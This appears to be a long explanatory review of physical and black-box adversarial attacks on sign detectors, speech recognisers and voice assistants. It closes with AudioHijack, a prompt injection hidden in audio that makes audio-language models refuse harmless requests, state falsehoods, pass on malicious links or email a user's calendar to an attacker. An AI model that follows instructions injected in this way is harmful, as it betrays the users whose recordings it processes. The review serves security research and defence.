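Lu and colleagues were therefore right that fooling a classifier does not imply fooling a detector, but wrong to doubt that a pattern could fool a detector from many positions. Success still depends on distance. An earlier demonstration, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), hid a sign from the detector until the camera was close, when it would probably be too late for a car to brake. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested a newer attack that alters the edges of signs and found that its success fell with distance, though the A4 prints it used were much smaller than real signs.

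The 2018 experiments did not test moving vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial sign reader on the road. But in the broadest test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to hide signs from four car models of popular brands, and 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

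Part of the reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there were ten such moments and they were independent, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time would succeed only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one that hides it 63.5% of the time, as the stickers did against YOLO outdoors, would succeed 1% of the time. Real video frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. Wang and colleagues also had no access to the cars' models and computed their attacks on public ones, which probably explains some of the failures.

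### What a room does to sound

A microphone first picks up the sound that comes straight from the loudspeaker, then its echoes from the walls and furniture. The room impulse response, h, is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. A recording x is a sequence of such clicks of different heights, so the microphone receives the sum of many delayed and scaled copies of h:

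x_h(n) = sum over m of x(m) · h(n − m)

This operation is called convolution. For example, if h = (1, 0, 0.5), the direct sound arrives at full strength and one echo arrives two samples later at half strength. When the loudspeaker plays (4, 2), the microphone records (4, 2, 2, 1).

Real echoes last much longer. Engineers measure them by reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. In the rooms described below it was about 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, longer than an average spoken word, so the echo of each word overlaps the next. The impulse response also changes whenever the loudspeaker, the microphone or a piece of furniture moves. But convolution is easy to differentiate, because raising sample m of the input by one raises sample n of the result by h(n − m). An attacker can therefore apply EOT with the echoes of random rooms as the distortions.

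Like echo, background noise can disrupt a perturbation played aloud, and so can loudspeakers and microphones, which weaken some frequencies. The attacker also cannot know where the recogniser's first frame will start. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), a timing error of less than a millisecond can make a very faint perturbation fail.

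### Exact sentences through a loudspeaker

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, included three of these effects in the search: a filter for the frequencies that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce poorly, impulse responses, and white noise. Their attack worked through the air on a recogniser with a recurrent network. Ettenhofer and colleagues later noted that the target sentences had only two or three words. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *IMPERIO*, write that the attacker needed access to the room to play the audio during the search.

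*CommanderSong* (2018) hid 12 commands, such as "turn on GPS", in 26 songs and attacked the speech recogniser Kaldi, both by feeding it the audio files directly and by playing them aloud. Schönherr and colleagues object that the over-the-air test was unsystematic and that the attackers had to adjust their settings to the particular loudspeaker and recording device. The result is therefore evidence only about equipment the attackers had prepared for. Another attack, by Szurley and Kolter, worked only in a chamber built to absorb echoes.

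Schönherr and colleagues designed Imperio to work in rooms the attacker has never seen. They simulated box-shaped rooms with random sizes, reverberation times and positions for the loudspeaker and microphone. They generated a new room after every ten gradient steps, for up to 2,000 rounds. They then played each of 20 adversarial examples five times and counted the examples that Kaldi transcribed as the exact target sentence.

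Ettenhofer and colleagues' 2023 algorithm used eight new simulated rooms in every step, along with noise and random delays. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) optimised over more than 700 simulated rooms at once. The table distinguishes between simulated rooms, real rooms to which the attackers had tuned the search, and rooms they had not prepared for.

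| Attack | Where the researchers tested it | Exact target sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 algorithm, "Please open the door" | Simulated rooms | 86% of trials |
| Same | Office, not tuned, 0.5 m | Never |
| Same | Same office, tuned | 8.4% of playbacks |
| Imperio, speech | Laboratory, not tuned, about 3 m | 5 of 20 examples |
| Same | Same laboratory, tuned | 2 of 20 examples |
| Imperio, speech, longer simulated echoes | Lecture room, meeting room and office, 1.9 to 3.7 m | 2, 1 and 1 of 20 examples |
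| 2026 attack on Wav2Vec | One real room, no distance given | 4 of 10 playbacks |

The first two rows show most clearly the risk of relying on simulated rooms. Qin and colleagues' echo-resistant attack also relied on them. In the office, the word error rate against the target was at least 94.8% for every version of the 2023 attack. For the version designed to resist echoes, it rose to 97.6% at 2 metres and 99.0% at 3 metres. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out the characteristics of the loudspeaker and microphone.

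The two teams disagree about whether knowing the room helps an attack. Ettenhofer and colleagues did better after restricting the simulated reverberation time to between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds, but they found this range by trying several in the office itself. With that range, two of their 50 recordings worked on every playback and accounted for nearly half of the successes. Schönherr and colleagues conclude that a generic attack is stronger than one tuned to the room. Their word error rates support this for speech, but across speech, music and birdsong together, the generic and tuned attacks each had six exact successes out of 60.

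Imperio's success rates are low for an attack that its paper calls highly robust. Imperio argues that an attacker can compute many adversarial examples and needs only one that works. That is fair if the attacker can tell in advance which one will work in the victim's room, but the published counts don't show whether the same examples succeeded in different rooms. One did succeed in the office when the loudspeaker was outside the open door. Ettenhofer and colleagues also cite a stronger result, Metamorph, an attack on DeepSpeech that used impulse responses measured in real rooms. Chen and colleagues reported that it succeeded at up to 6 metres without a line of sight. GhostPrefix succeeded far more often than any attack in the table, but mostly from within arm's reach of the microphone.

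Protopopov's experiment tested which parts of the simulation matter. The attack never succeeded without simulated rooms, and the word error rate was 87% instead of 9%. It succeeded once without random delays, and twice without the filter for the loudspeaker and microphone. Each figure comes from ten playbacks of a single sound, so only the effect of the rooms is clear.

### The price in audibility

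To withstand echoes, Ettenhofer and colleagues' perturbation has to be about seven decibels stronger relative to the speech, or roughly five times the energy. Their listeners judged only 2% of these recordings to be clean. Adding the model of hearing raised this to 6%, compared with 36% when the perturbation did not have to survive being played in a room.

Imperio reports a similar trade-off between hiding a perturbation and making it survive playback. In the laboratory, with the shorter simulated echoes, the number of successful examples fell from five to zero when Schönherr and colleagues applied hearing thresholds. With echoes 16 times as long, two of 20 succeeded with or without the thresholds. But the masked examples had an average segmental signal-to-noise ratio of 5.5 dB, so the perturbation had more than a quarter of the speech's energy.

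Protopopov found, by contrast, that a stronger masking penalty raised the success rate from zero to 40%. But the masked version also ran for 11.5 hours instead of one, so the longer search may explain the gain better than the masking. People still heard the perturbation as noise, and the computation grew so quickly with the penalty that Protopopov stopped well before reaching the intended level.

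An attack is easier when it does not have to produce a particular sentence or keep the perturbation faint. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* describes an attack that resynthesises the whole recording and is meant only to cause transcription errors. When 100 utterances were played aloud and re-recorded in one indoor setting, the attack produced a word error rate of 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for unaltered speech played and re-recorded in the same way.

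## Can an attacker succeed without seeing inside the system?

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients can compute the perturbation on a substitute model whose gradients are available and rely on it to transfer, meaning that it also fools the target. Alternatively, the attacker can estimate a useful direction for the perturbation from the target's outputs on slightly different inputs. Both methods work against image classifiers. Researchers have long disagreed about whether speech perturbations transfer, which seems to depend mainly on the attacker's goal and on what the substitute and target recognisers have in common.

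### Estimating a direction from the answers

If the target returns probabilities, one query gives the attacker the loss for any image. Two queries give the slope for a single pixel value, one with that value slightly higher and one with it slightly lower:

gᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ is an image that is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. If the loss is 2.32 when value i is raised by 0.01 and 2.28 when it is lowered by 0.01, the slope is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. This finite-difference estimate is accurate but takes many queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and each needs two queries, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries. A PGD attack with 20 steps would need about six million queries, which would take a week at ten per second.

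Score-based methods, which use the probabilities, avoid measuring every value separately. The attacker can change whole blocks of pixels together. A grid of 32 by 32 blocks in three colours has only 3,072 values, so one gradient takes 6,144 queries. Or the attacker can move all the pixels at once in a random direction, measure the slope along it, and multiply the direction by that slope. The average over many random directions approaches the true gradient. With 50 directions, which take 100 queries, a step along the estimate raises the loss only about 1.8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes about 3,000 times fewer queries than measuring every value separately, so the attacker can take many such steps. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, without estimating a gradient. It is limited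 to 5,000 queries, less than 2% of the number needed for one full finite-difference gradient.

If the target returns only a label, an attacker usually can't measure a slope, because a small change leaves the label the same. Decision-based attackers work at the boundary between two labels instead. To pass off a panda as a gibbon, they start with a photograph of a gibbon and blend in the panda picture until the label is about to change. Repeated halving finds this point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures in ten queries. They then estimate which way the boundary faces by trying small random changes and noting which ones keep the label "gibbon". Using this estimate, they step away from the boundary, move closer to the panda picture and repeat. Wiyatno and colleagues review methods of both kinds, including zeroth-order optimisation, which uses scores, and the boundary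 attack, which needs only labels.

### Transfer between image models

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples computed on one image classifier can also fool another, which is called transfer. For *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained several copies of a small network to recognise handwritten digits. Every targeted adversarial example they computed on one copy also produced the chosen digit on the others.

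Adversarial examples are harder to transfer to another network when the attacker specifies the output more exactly. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and tested the resulting examples on a second network. More than 30% transferred when the attack had to set only the most likely label. When it also had to set the order of the next few labels, the rate fell to about 10%, no better than chance, although the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on the original network.

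Perturbations computed on several open encoders also transfer to commercial vision-language models. In the 2026 tests by Shahgir and colleagues described earlier, the best success rates ranged from 37% to 72%, but the attacks changed the images much more than an attacker with access to the model's gradients would need to. An attack counted as a success if the model's caption resembled that of the target image, which is easier to achieve than an exact output.

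### Why exact sentences rarely transfer between recognisers

Cisse and colleagues played two recordings to Google Voice and concluded that perturbations of speech also transfer. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a far larger scale. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech with the same data and settings but different random seeds, and chose 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack to make one copy output phrases such as "open the door".

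None of the 17,243 adversarial examples produced the chosen phrase on another copy of the recogniser, and the phrase was not among the ten most likely transcriptions. The researchers suspected that Carlini and Wagner's attack stops too close to the decision boundary, so they repeated the test with PGD, which makes the first recogniser more confident. None of those 239,968 examples transferred either. Training further copies with the same random seed made no difference.

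Perturbations can fail to transfer even between speech recognisers trained with identical set-ups. *The Faults in our ASRs* attributes this to graphics cards, which introduce small random differences into training and so produce different networks. Those differences alone don't explain why transfer fails, because separately trained image classifiers also differ, and perturbations often transfer between them.

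The copies did share some weaknesses. When the attackers targeted the recogniser's second-ranked transcription, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb", 6.5% of the low-confidence examples and 40% of the high-confidence ones transferred. For the third-ranked transcription, the rates were 3% and 31%.

In the 2022 study, Abdullah and colleagues looked for the causes by changing one part of a recogniser at a time. On a full-sized recogniser the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they changed, so they built a toy version with about 250,000 parameters that recognised the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies of each variant and set no fixed limit on perturbation size.

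| Variant of the toy recogniser | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Handwritten digits as input instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of cepstral features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

With a single label as output, the recogniser behaved like an image classifier. The longer output reduced transfer most, and nearly all of that drop may be because all four numbers had to transfer together. If each transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would do so about 3% of the time (0.42⁴). Abdullah and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind are unlikely to produce chosen sentences on real recognisers, which need long outputs and large vocabularies. However, many newer recognisers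 no longer use cepstral features or recurrent layers, which were two of the other obstacles. Removing the recurrent layers was not enough by itself, since nothing transferred between full-sized convolutional recognisers either.

*The Faults in our ASRs* discusses one exception, in which the songs from *CommanderSong*, computed on Kaldi, also worked on the commercial recogniser iFlytek, though not on DeepSpeech. It suggests this was likely because iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model, that is, trained it further on its own data. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) instead points to the random noise that the *CommanderSong* attackers added during the search, which made their perturbations sturdier, while perturbations computed on DeepSpeech may have fitted that one network too closely. Later work gives some support to both explanations.

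### Queries, songs and spoken commands

Attackers who use queries do not depend on transfer, but they need many queries to attack a speech recogniser. Five seconds of sound contain 80,000 values, so estimating one gradient by finite differences takes 160,000 queries. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that an early score-based targeted attack by Taori and colleagues took about 300,000 queries, while Occam, a targeted attack that uses only the final transcript, took about 10,000. The target's operator can also easily notice so many nearly identical recordings.

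Devil's Whisper, which Chen and colleagues published in 2020, combined a substitute model with the confidence scores that the target returned, which reduced the number of queries to about 1,500. According to Fang and colleagues' summary, it succeeded against commercial speech services and voice-controlled devices about 60% of the time with audio files and about 50% over the air. An attacker cannot use it in this form if the target returns no scores.

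Fang and colleagues computed their adversarial examples without sending any queries. They used four small open recognisers as substitutes, two convolutional and two based on transformers, and hid ten short commands in songs. They started with a synthetic voice speaking the command, mixed into the song at the lowest volume at which all four substitutes still recognised it. They then adjusted this sound using each substitute in turn, allowing larger changes where the song was louder.

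All ten commands worked on four online services (Microsoft Azure, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI's Whisper), with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.9 dB. Carlini and Wagner's attack, run for comparison, failed for every command on every service. The ten commands also worked over the air on Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.8 dB.

The 100% success rate, however, rests on a lenient criterion, because a command counted as a success if at least one adversarial example produced it. Over the air, the researchers made ten examples per command and played each up to three times, and on average 6.6 of the ten worked. The loudspeaker stood only about 10 centimetres from the device in a quiet office. Listeners also noticed the changes. Through headphones, they judged only 6% of the altered songs to be normal, compared with 92% of the originals. They heard speech in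 46% of the altered songs and identified 23% of the commands after a second hearing.

It is also debatable whether this is the kind of transfer that Abdullah and colleagues had ruled out. The perturbation starts as a real spoken command, and one term in the loss keeps its cepstral features close to those of that command. A good recogniser should pick up some quiet speech under music. Two of Fang and colleagues' results suggest that this resemblance to speech matters. With only one substitute, the attack succeeded 81% of the time on average, so combining several substitutes cannot be the main reason for its success. More accurate recognisers also seemed easier to attack, and the perturbations that worked on them were generally quieter. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can plant a command without queries, but it does not show that faint perturbations with no resemblance to the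 command would transfer.

### Recognisers that learned in the same way

Olivier and colleagues, including one of the main researchers behind the negative results, found that perturbations transferred much more between self-supervised recognisers. These models first learn from unlabelled speech, typically by filling in hidden parts of a recording, and then learn to transcribe. The researchers added up the losses of two such models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and ran the search for 10,000 steps. They left dropout on, which switches off random parts of a network at each step and so keeps the perturbation from depending on any one part. They used a third model to choose which version of the perturbation to keep.

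They computed 85 adversarial examples with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB and tested them on 12 other recognisers:

| Pretraining of the target | Number of models | Target words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on the same kind of recordings | 6 | 50–81% |
| Self-supervised, on different or additional recordings | 2 | 20–22% |
| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6–8% |

The score is one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so it doesn't measure how often the whole sentence was transcribed exactly. If each word were independently correct 81% of the time, a five-word sentence would be entirely correct 35% of the time, or 3% of the time if each word were correct 50% of the time. The contrast with DeepSpeech is still large. As an untargeted attack, the same examples raised the word error rate to at least 100% on all eight self-supervised models and to between 63% and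 91% on the other four.

Olivier and colleagues compared versions of wav2vec 2.0 with and without pretraining to isolate its effect. Perturbations transferred partially between the pretrained versions with full fine-tuning, but hardly at all when only one model had been pretrained. Dropout improved transfer between pretrained models but did not help against models without pretraining. This supports the idea that sturdier perturbations transfer better, but only between models that are already similar.

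They argue that forcing an exact sentence relies on many features of the sound, so the attack does not transfer if the second recogniser has not learned most of them. A recogniser can transcribe speech using many different sets of features, whereas a model that has to reconstruct hidden sound must learn nearly all of them. To test the first part of this argument, they tried only adding "But" to the start of a transcript, which transferred 18% of the time between five small recognisers without self-supervised pretraining. They did not measure how much the features overlap. The explanation also fits poorly with Li and colleagues' finding that non-robust image features are of little use to networks that learn without labels.

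### Have shared open-weight encoders changed the answer?

Many organisations now fine-tune a public speech model and keep the result private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested how much protection this gives. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed untargeted perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, using only the public versions and sending no queries to the fine-tuned ones.

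The perturbations raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. They had the smallest effect on a Polish version of Whisper's large-v3-turbo model, whose rate rose from 9.6% to 68.4%. The same perturbations raised the average error rate of the public models to 136%, so fine-tuning gave some protection, but far too little to keep the transcripts usable. The weakness persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. This is strong evidence for the suspicion in *The Faults in our ASRs* that a fine-tuned model keeps the original model's weaknesses.

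Perturbations transfer less well between models that are similar only in how they learned. Those that Xie and colleagues computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to 19.1%, roughly half the rate they caused on wav2vec 2.0. Perturbations computed on HuBERT led to a rate of 21.2% on HuBERT and 12.0% on wav2vec 2.0. These perturbations barely affected the small Whisper model, which differs from both in its input, training and decoder.

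Shared encoders have therefore made black-box attacks much easier for an attacker who only wants to cause errors and can guess which public model the target came from. Hiding the fine-tuned weights does little to prevent this. It is less clear whether such an attacker can force an exact sentence, because Nafez and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks and Olivier and colleagues counted individual words. AudioHijack, an attack on audio-language models, has also transferred to commercial agents, but this doesn't settle the question because an agent may carry out a harmful request without producing a particular transcript. A targeted version of *TransferBreaker*'s test would fill this gap by showing how often a faint perturbation computed on a public recogniser makes private models fine-tuned from it output the attacker's exact sentence.

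## How do these perturbations relate to attacks on voice assistants?

Anyone who can get spoken commands into a voice assistant can use it to place calls, send messages or open doors. An adversarial perturbation is one way to do this, but most well-known attacks on assistants do not depend on the recogniser making a mistake. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides an assistant into the microphone and electronics that capture sound, the recogniser that turns it into text, and the part that carries out the command. Each part has its own weaknesses, and fixing one part does little to protect the others.

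### Commands that everyone can hear

The simplest attack is to say the command aloud. In April 2017, a US television advertisement for Burger King included the wake phrase that activates Google's assistant, followed by a question about a hamburger. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out a Wikipedia article, until Google blocked the recording the same day. The recognisers transcribed the request correctly, but nothing in the system checked whether the person speaking was authorised to make it.

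An attacker can also use a loudspeaker already in the room, such as the one in the victim's phone. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) cites two earlier studies in which malicious apps controlled phones by playing or injecting spoken commands. According to *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020), such apps need no special permissions from the operating system. The attack works about as far as ordinary speech carries. When Carlini and colleagues played plain commands from about three metres away over background noise, phones understood 85% of them.

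The remedy is to check who is speaking or ask for confirmation, but these checks have often been weak. In 2017, Siri checked for its owner's voice only in the wake phrase, then took commands from anyone. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice and played the wake phrase in 89 others, 35 of which activated it. Synthetic voices may resemble one another more than people's voices do, so the 39% rate may not hold for a human owner. Sugawara and colleagues found that many assistants did not authenticate the user, and that some that asked for a PIN let an attacker keep guessing.

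### Commands disguised as noise

A phone's owner may notice an audible command and cancel it, so Carlini and colleagues looked for sounds that phones recognise as commands but people do not. In their black-box attack, they reduced a spoken command to cepstral features and rebuilt a sound from those features alone. This removes detail that people need to follow speech but a recogniser does not use. They adjusted the process until the phone still recognised the command but they could no longer understand it.

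The researchers tested three commands on an Android phone and an iPhone, both using Google's recogniser. Over background noise, the phones understood 60% of the disguised commands, while people who listened online understood 41% of them and 81% of the plain commands. Results varied widely by command. The phones recognised the disguised wake phrase 95% of the time, while listeners understood it 22% of the time. The phones recognised the disguised command to call the emergency services 40% of the time, while listeners understood it 94% of the time, although the researchers had judged that recording unintelligible. The attack failed beyond 3.5 metres.

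Their white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser of an older statistical type, produced commands that were much harder for people to understand. The attackers used Sphinx's parameters to build a sound from scratch that contained the right sequence of speech sounds, each almost as short as Sphinx would accept. This made the commands hard for people to follow because they depend on the length of speech sounds far more than Sphinx does. Of 377 transcriptions by listeners, only one captured the meaning of the command. When the researchers placed the noise between two spoken sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

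Sphinx recognised one such command in 82 of 100 playbacks at a distance of half a metre. The attackers had fitted that command to one particular loudspeaker, and it took 32 hours to compute because they had to play and re-record the sound throughout the search. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) later presented hidden commands that require no knowledge of the model and do not depend on particular microphones or loudspeakers.

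Disguised commands sound unlike natural speech, which makes them easier to detect. A simple classifier caught 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. It caught only 69% of the white-box commands, which were not in its training data. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might design commands to defeat it.

### Ultrasound

People hear nothing above about 20 kHz, but many microphones respond to ultrasound, and they distort it in a way that can bring a hidden voice back into the audible range. The output of an ideal microphone is proportional to the incoming sound s. A real microphone adds a small squared term:

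output = A·s + B·s²

Zhang and colleagues made the strength of an ultrasonic tone follow a voice signal m, so that s = (1 + m) · cos(2πft), where f is the frequency of the tone. Squaring this gives

s² = ½(1 + 2m + m²) + terms at frequencies around 2f

The microphone's electronics filter out everything above the audible range, which removes the A term and the terms around 2f. This leaves a constant, some distortion from m², and B·m, which is the original voice. The recogniser therefore receives a spoken command that was never audible in the room.

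The researchers tested seven recognisers, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, on 16 types of device, from phones to a car. Every type except one phone model transcribed a complete command correctly at some distance. The maximum range was 175 centimetres for one phone and 165 for an Amazon Echo, but no more than 8 for three other phones. These differences came mostly from the microphones and other audio hardware, since phones running the same recogniser had very different ranges. An Apple Watch carried out a short command every time in an office, but only 80% of the time with café noise and 30% of the time with street noise.

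In *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) sent inaudible commands to an Android phone from three metres with 100% success and to an Echo from two metres with 80%. Greater distances need louder ultrasound, but loudspeakers distort sound in the same way as microphones, so a loudspeaker starts to emit the command audibly as its volume rises. According to Sugawara and colleagues, Roy and others avoided this by splitting the signal between 61 loudspeakers, and reached 7.6 metres. A team at the University of Texas at San Antonio instead hid near-ultrasonic commands in sound that reaches the victim over the internet, so the attacker does not have to be nearby (UTSA, *Researchers reveal inaudible cyber-attacks on voice assistant devices*).

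The most direct fix is a microphone that suppresses ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues point out that the phone model that rejected their command already does this well. Software can also check for traces of the distortion. Their classifier sorted all 14 test recordings correctly, but they had trained it on only ten recordings, and every voice was synthetic. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) describes another detector, EarArray, which relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound as it travels.

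### Light

Sugawara and colleagues found that the small microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. If a laser's brightness follows the waveform of a spoken command, a microphone in the beam produces the corresponding electrical signal. They took control of devices that used Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Facebook's Portal. The attack worked from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could safely test, and also worked through closed windows and between buildings. A laser pointer's power was enough for many smart home devices, while phones and tablets needed about twelve times as much.

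The range far exceeds that of any sound-based attack described here, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to hit a tiny opening. A cover that admits sound and blocks light would defeat the attack. A device with several microphones could also detect the attack, because only one of them would pick up a voice. Because authentication was missing, the researchers could unlock front doors, shop at the owner's expense, and start cars linked to the owner's account.

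### Which of these are adversarial examples?

Cisse and colleagues started with an ordinary recording and looked for a small change that would make the recogniser make a mistake while people still heard the same words. Whether an attack on a voice assistant fits this description depends on what a person would hear in the recording from the assistant's microphone.

| Attack | What people in the room hear | What the recording contains, to a person | What the recogniser writes |
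|---|---|---|---|
| Audible command | The command | The command | The command |
| Hidden voice command | Noise | Noise | The command |
| Ultrasound | Nothing | The command, slightly distorted | The command |
| Light | Nothing | The command | The command |
| Adversarial perturbation | Ordinary speech or music | Ordinary speech or music | The command |

Attacks that use audible commands, ultrasound or light do not involve adversarial examples, because the recogniser transcribes the command correctly. A more accurate recogniser would transcribe these commands more reliably, and training it to resist perturbations would not stop the attacks. A microphone that blocks ultrasound would not stop perturbations, because they lie in the same frequency range as speech.

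Hidden voice commands exploit a difference between people and the model. Carlini and colleagues describe them as an evasion attack, the wider family that includes adversarial examples. But they are not adversarial examples in Cisse's sense, because the resulting audio does not have to stay close to any harmless recording. Only the last row of the table fully fits that sense. It includes *CommanderSong*, Devil's Whisper and, more loosely, GhostPrefix.

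### From commands to models that act

The assistants in these studies compared a transcript with predefined commands. An attacker therefore had to make the recogniser transcribe one of these commands accurately, which is the hardest kind of attack to transfer to an unknown recogniser.

An audio-language model is a large language model that takes in sound directly, as embeddings or discrete audio tokens, together with any text from the user. It composes its own reply, and some products also let it use software tools, such as web search or email. The attacker no longer needs a particular transcript, because any reply that leads to the harmful action is enough.

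The attack also reaches the victim by a different route. When a user asks the model to summarise a recorded meeting, the model processes the request and the recording as one sequence and may treat something in the recording as an instruction rather than as data. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs neither a wake phrase nor a loudspeaker near the device, since the user supplies the recording.

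### AudioHijack

The most thorough test of this idea so far is AudioHijack, which researchers from Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. Their paper, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, assumes an attacker who can alter a recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. The attacker chooses a reply r, such as one that announces a web search, and looks for an altered recording x̂ that minimises

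average over requests u of L(M(x̂, u), r) + a · ‖x̂ − x∗h‖₂ + b · max(κ − W, 0)

M(x̂, u) is the model's reply to request u about the recording, and L measures how far it is from r. Averaging over many sample requests applies expectation over transformation to the user's words instead of camera angles or rooms. The researchers tested this on Voxtral-Mini, an open model from Mistral, and found that perturbations computed for a single request succeeded between 18% and 65% of the time with new requests, depending on the behaviour, while those computed for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time for every behaviour.

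The second term disguises the perturbation as ordinary reverberation by penalising departures from x∗h, the original recording with the natural echo of a room. The attackers convolve each short stretch of the recording with an echo pattern that they adjust during the search, rather than adding a faint sound. In the third term, W is the share of the model's attention that goes to the recording while it generates the reply. The loss rises if W falls below the threshold κ, which keeps the user's request from drawing too much attention away from the altered sound.

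Models with discrete audio tokens pose an extra difficulty because they replace each piece of sound with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and this choice has no useful gradient. The researchers kept this choice in the forward pass but used a smooth, randomly sampled mixture of the entries in the backward pass.

They tested 13 open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, for six kinds of misbehaviour. The model might claim that it could not hear the recording, refuse a harmless request, state something false, pass on a malicious link, adopt a strange persona, or misuse a tool. On requests not used in the search, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%. Both the lowest and highest rates were for tool misuse, which the researchers could test on only three models. The lowest was for a two-step task in which the model had to read the user's calendar and email the contents to the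 attacker. Voxtral-Mini completed this task only 59% of the time, often failing because it asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

SpeechGPT was the exception among the 13, with the attack producing the intended behaviour only 15% to 42% of the time, depending on the category. The researchers attribute this to the model's small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker little room for fine adjustments. The attack is also less effective on long recordings. Against the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of audio succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but only 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

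### Three commercial agents

The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial models, which they call voice agents, through the vendors' programming interfaces. They had computed these recordings using the open versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. The table shows how often each agent behaved as intended.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral-Mini | Mistral's Voxtral-Small |
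|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each behaviour, the researchers used 50 trials that had already succeeded on their own copy of a model. The success rates therefore measure how often a working attack carries over, and a fresh attempt would succeed less often. Attacks aimed at the two most damaging behaviours, passing on links and misusing tools, succeeded between 14% and 67% of the time.

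The first two agents are closely related to the models used in the search. Only the Voxtral-Small experiment measures transfer to a substantially different system, and even Voxtral-Small shares an audio encoder with Voxtral-Mini, though its language model is much larger. This agrees with the previous section's finding that weaknesses transfer between models that share an encoder. The attack needs the weights of a closely related model, and the researchers describe transfer between model families as insufficient. They did not test ChatGPT, Gemini or Siri.

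The researchers reported the weakness to both vendors. According to Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Mistral did not answer a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Microsoft thanked the researchers but noted that they had interacted directly with the model, whereas developers can build further safeguards into finished applications. That is a fair limit on the result, since the researchers also defined the agents' tools, but Microsoft's response does not show that developers actually add such safeguards.

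### Is the attack inaudible?

AudioHijack changes audible sound at the frequencies already present in the speech or music. A listener would hear the altered recording, with its echo, and the attackers hope the echo won't arouse suspicion. Several press reports wrongly describe AudioHijack as if it were DolphinAttack. La Nación's *Así funciona AudioHijack* refers to sound at imperceptible frequencies, although it also mentions reverberation. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy alarmują. Niesłyszalne polecenia mogą manipulować sztuczną inteligencją* describes "malicious frequencies" that the ear cannot register. Futurism and an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), call the sounds inaudible.

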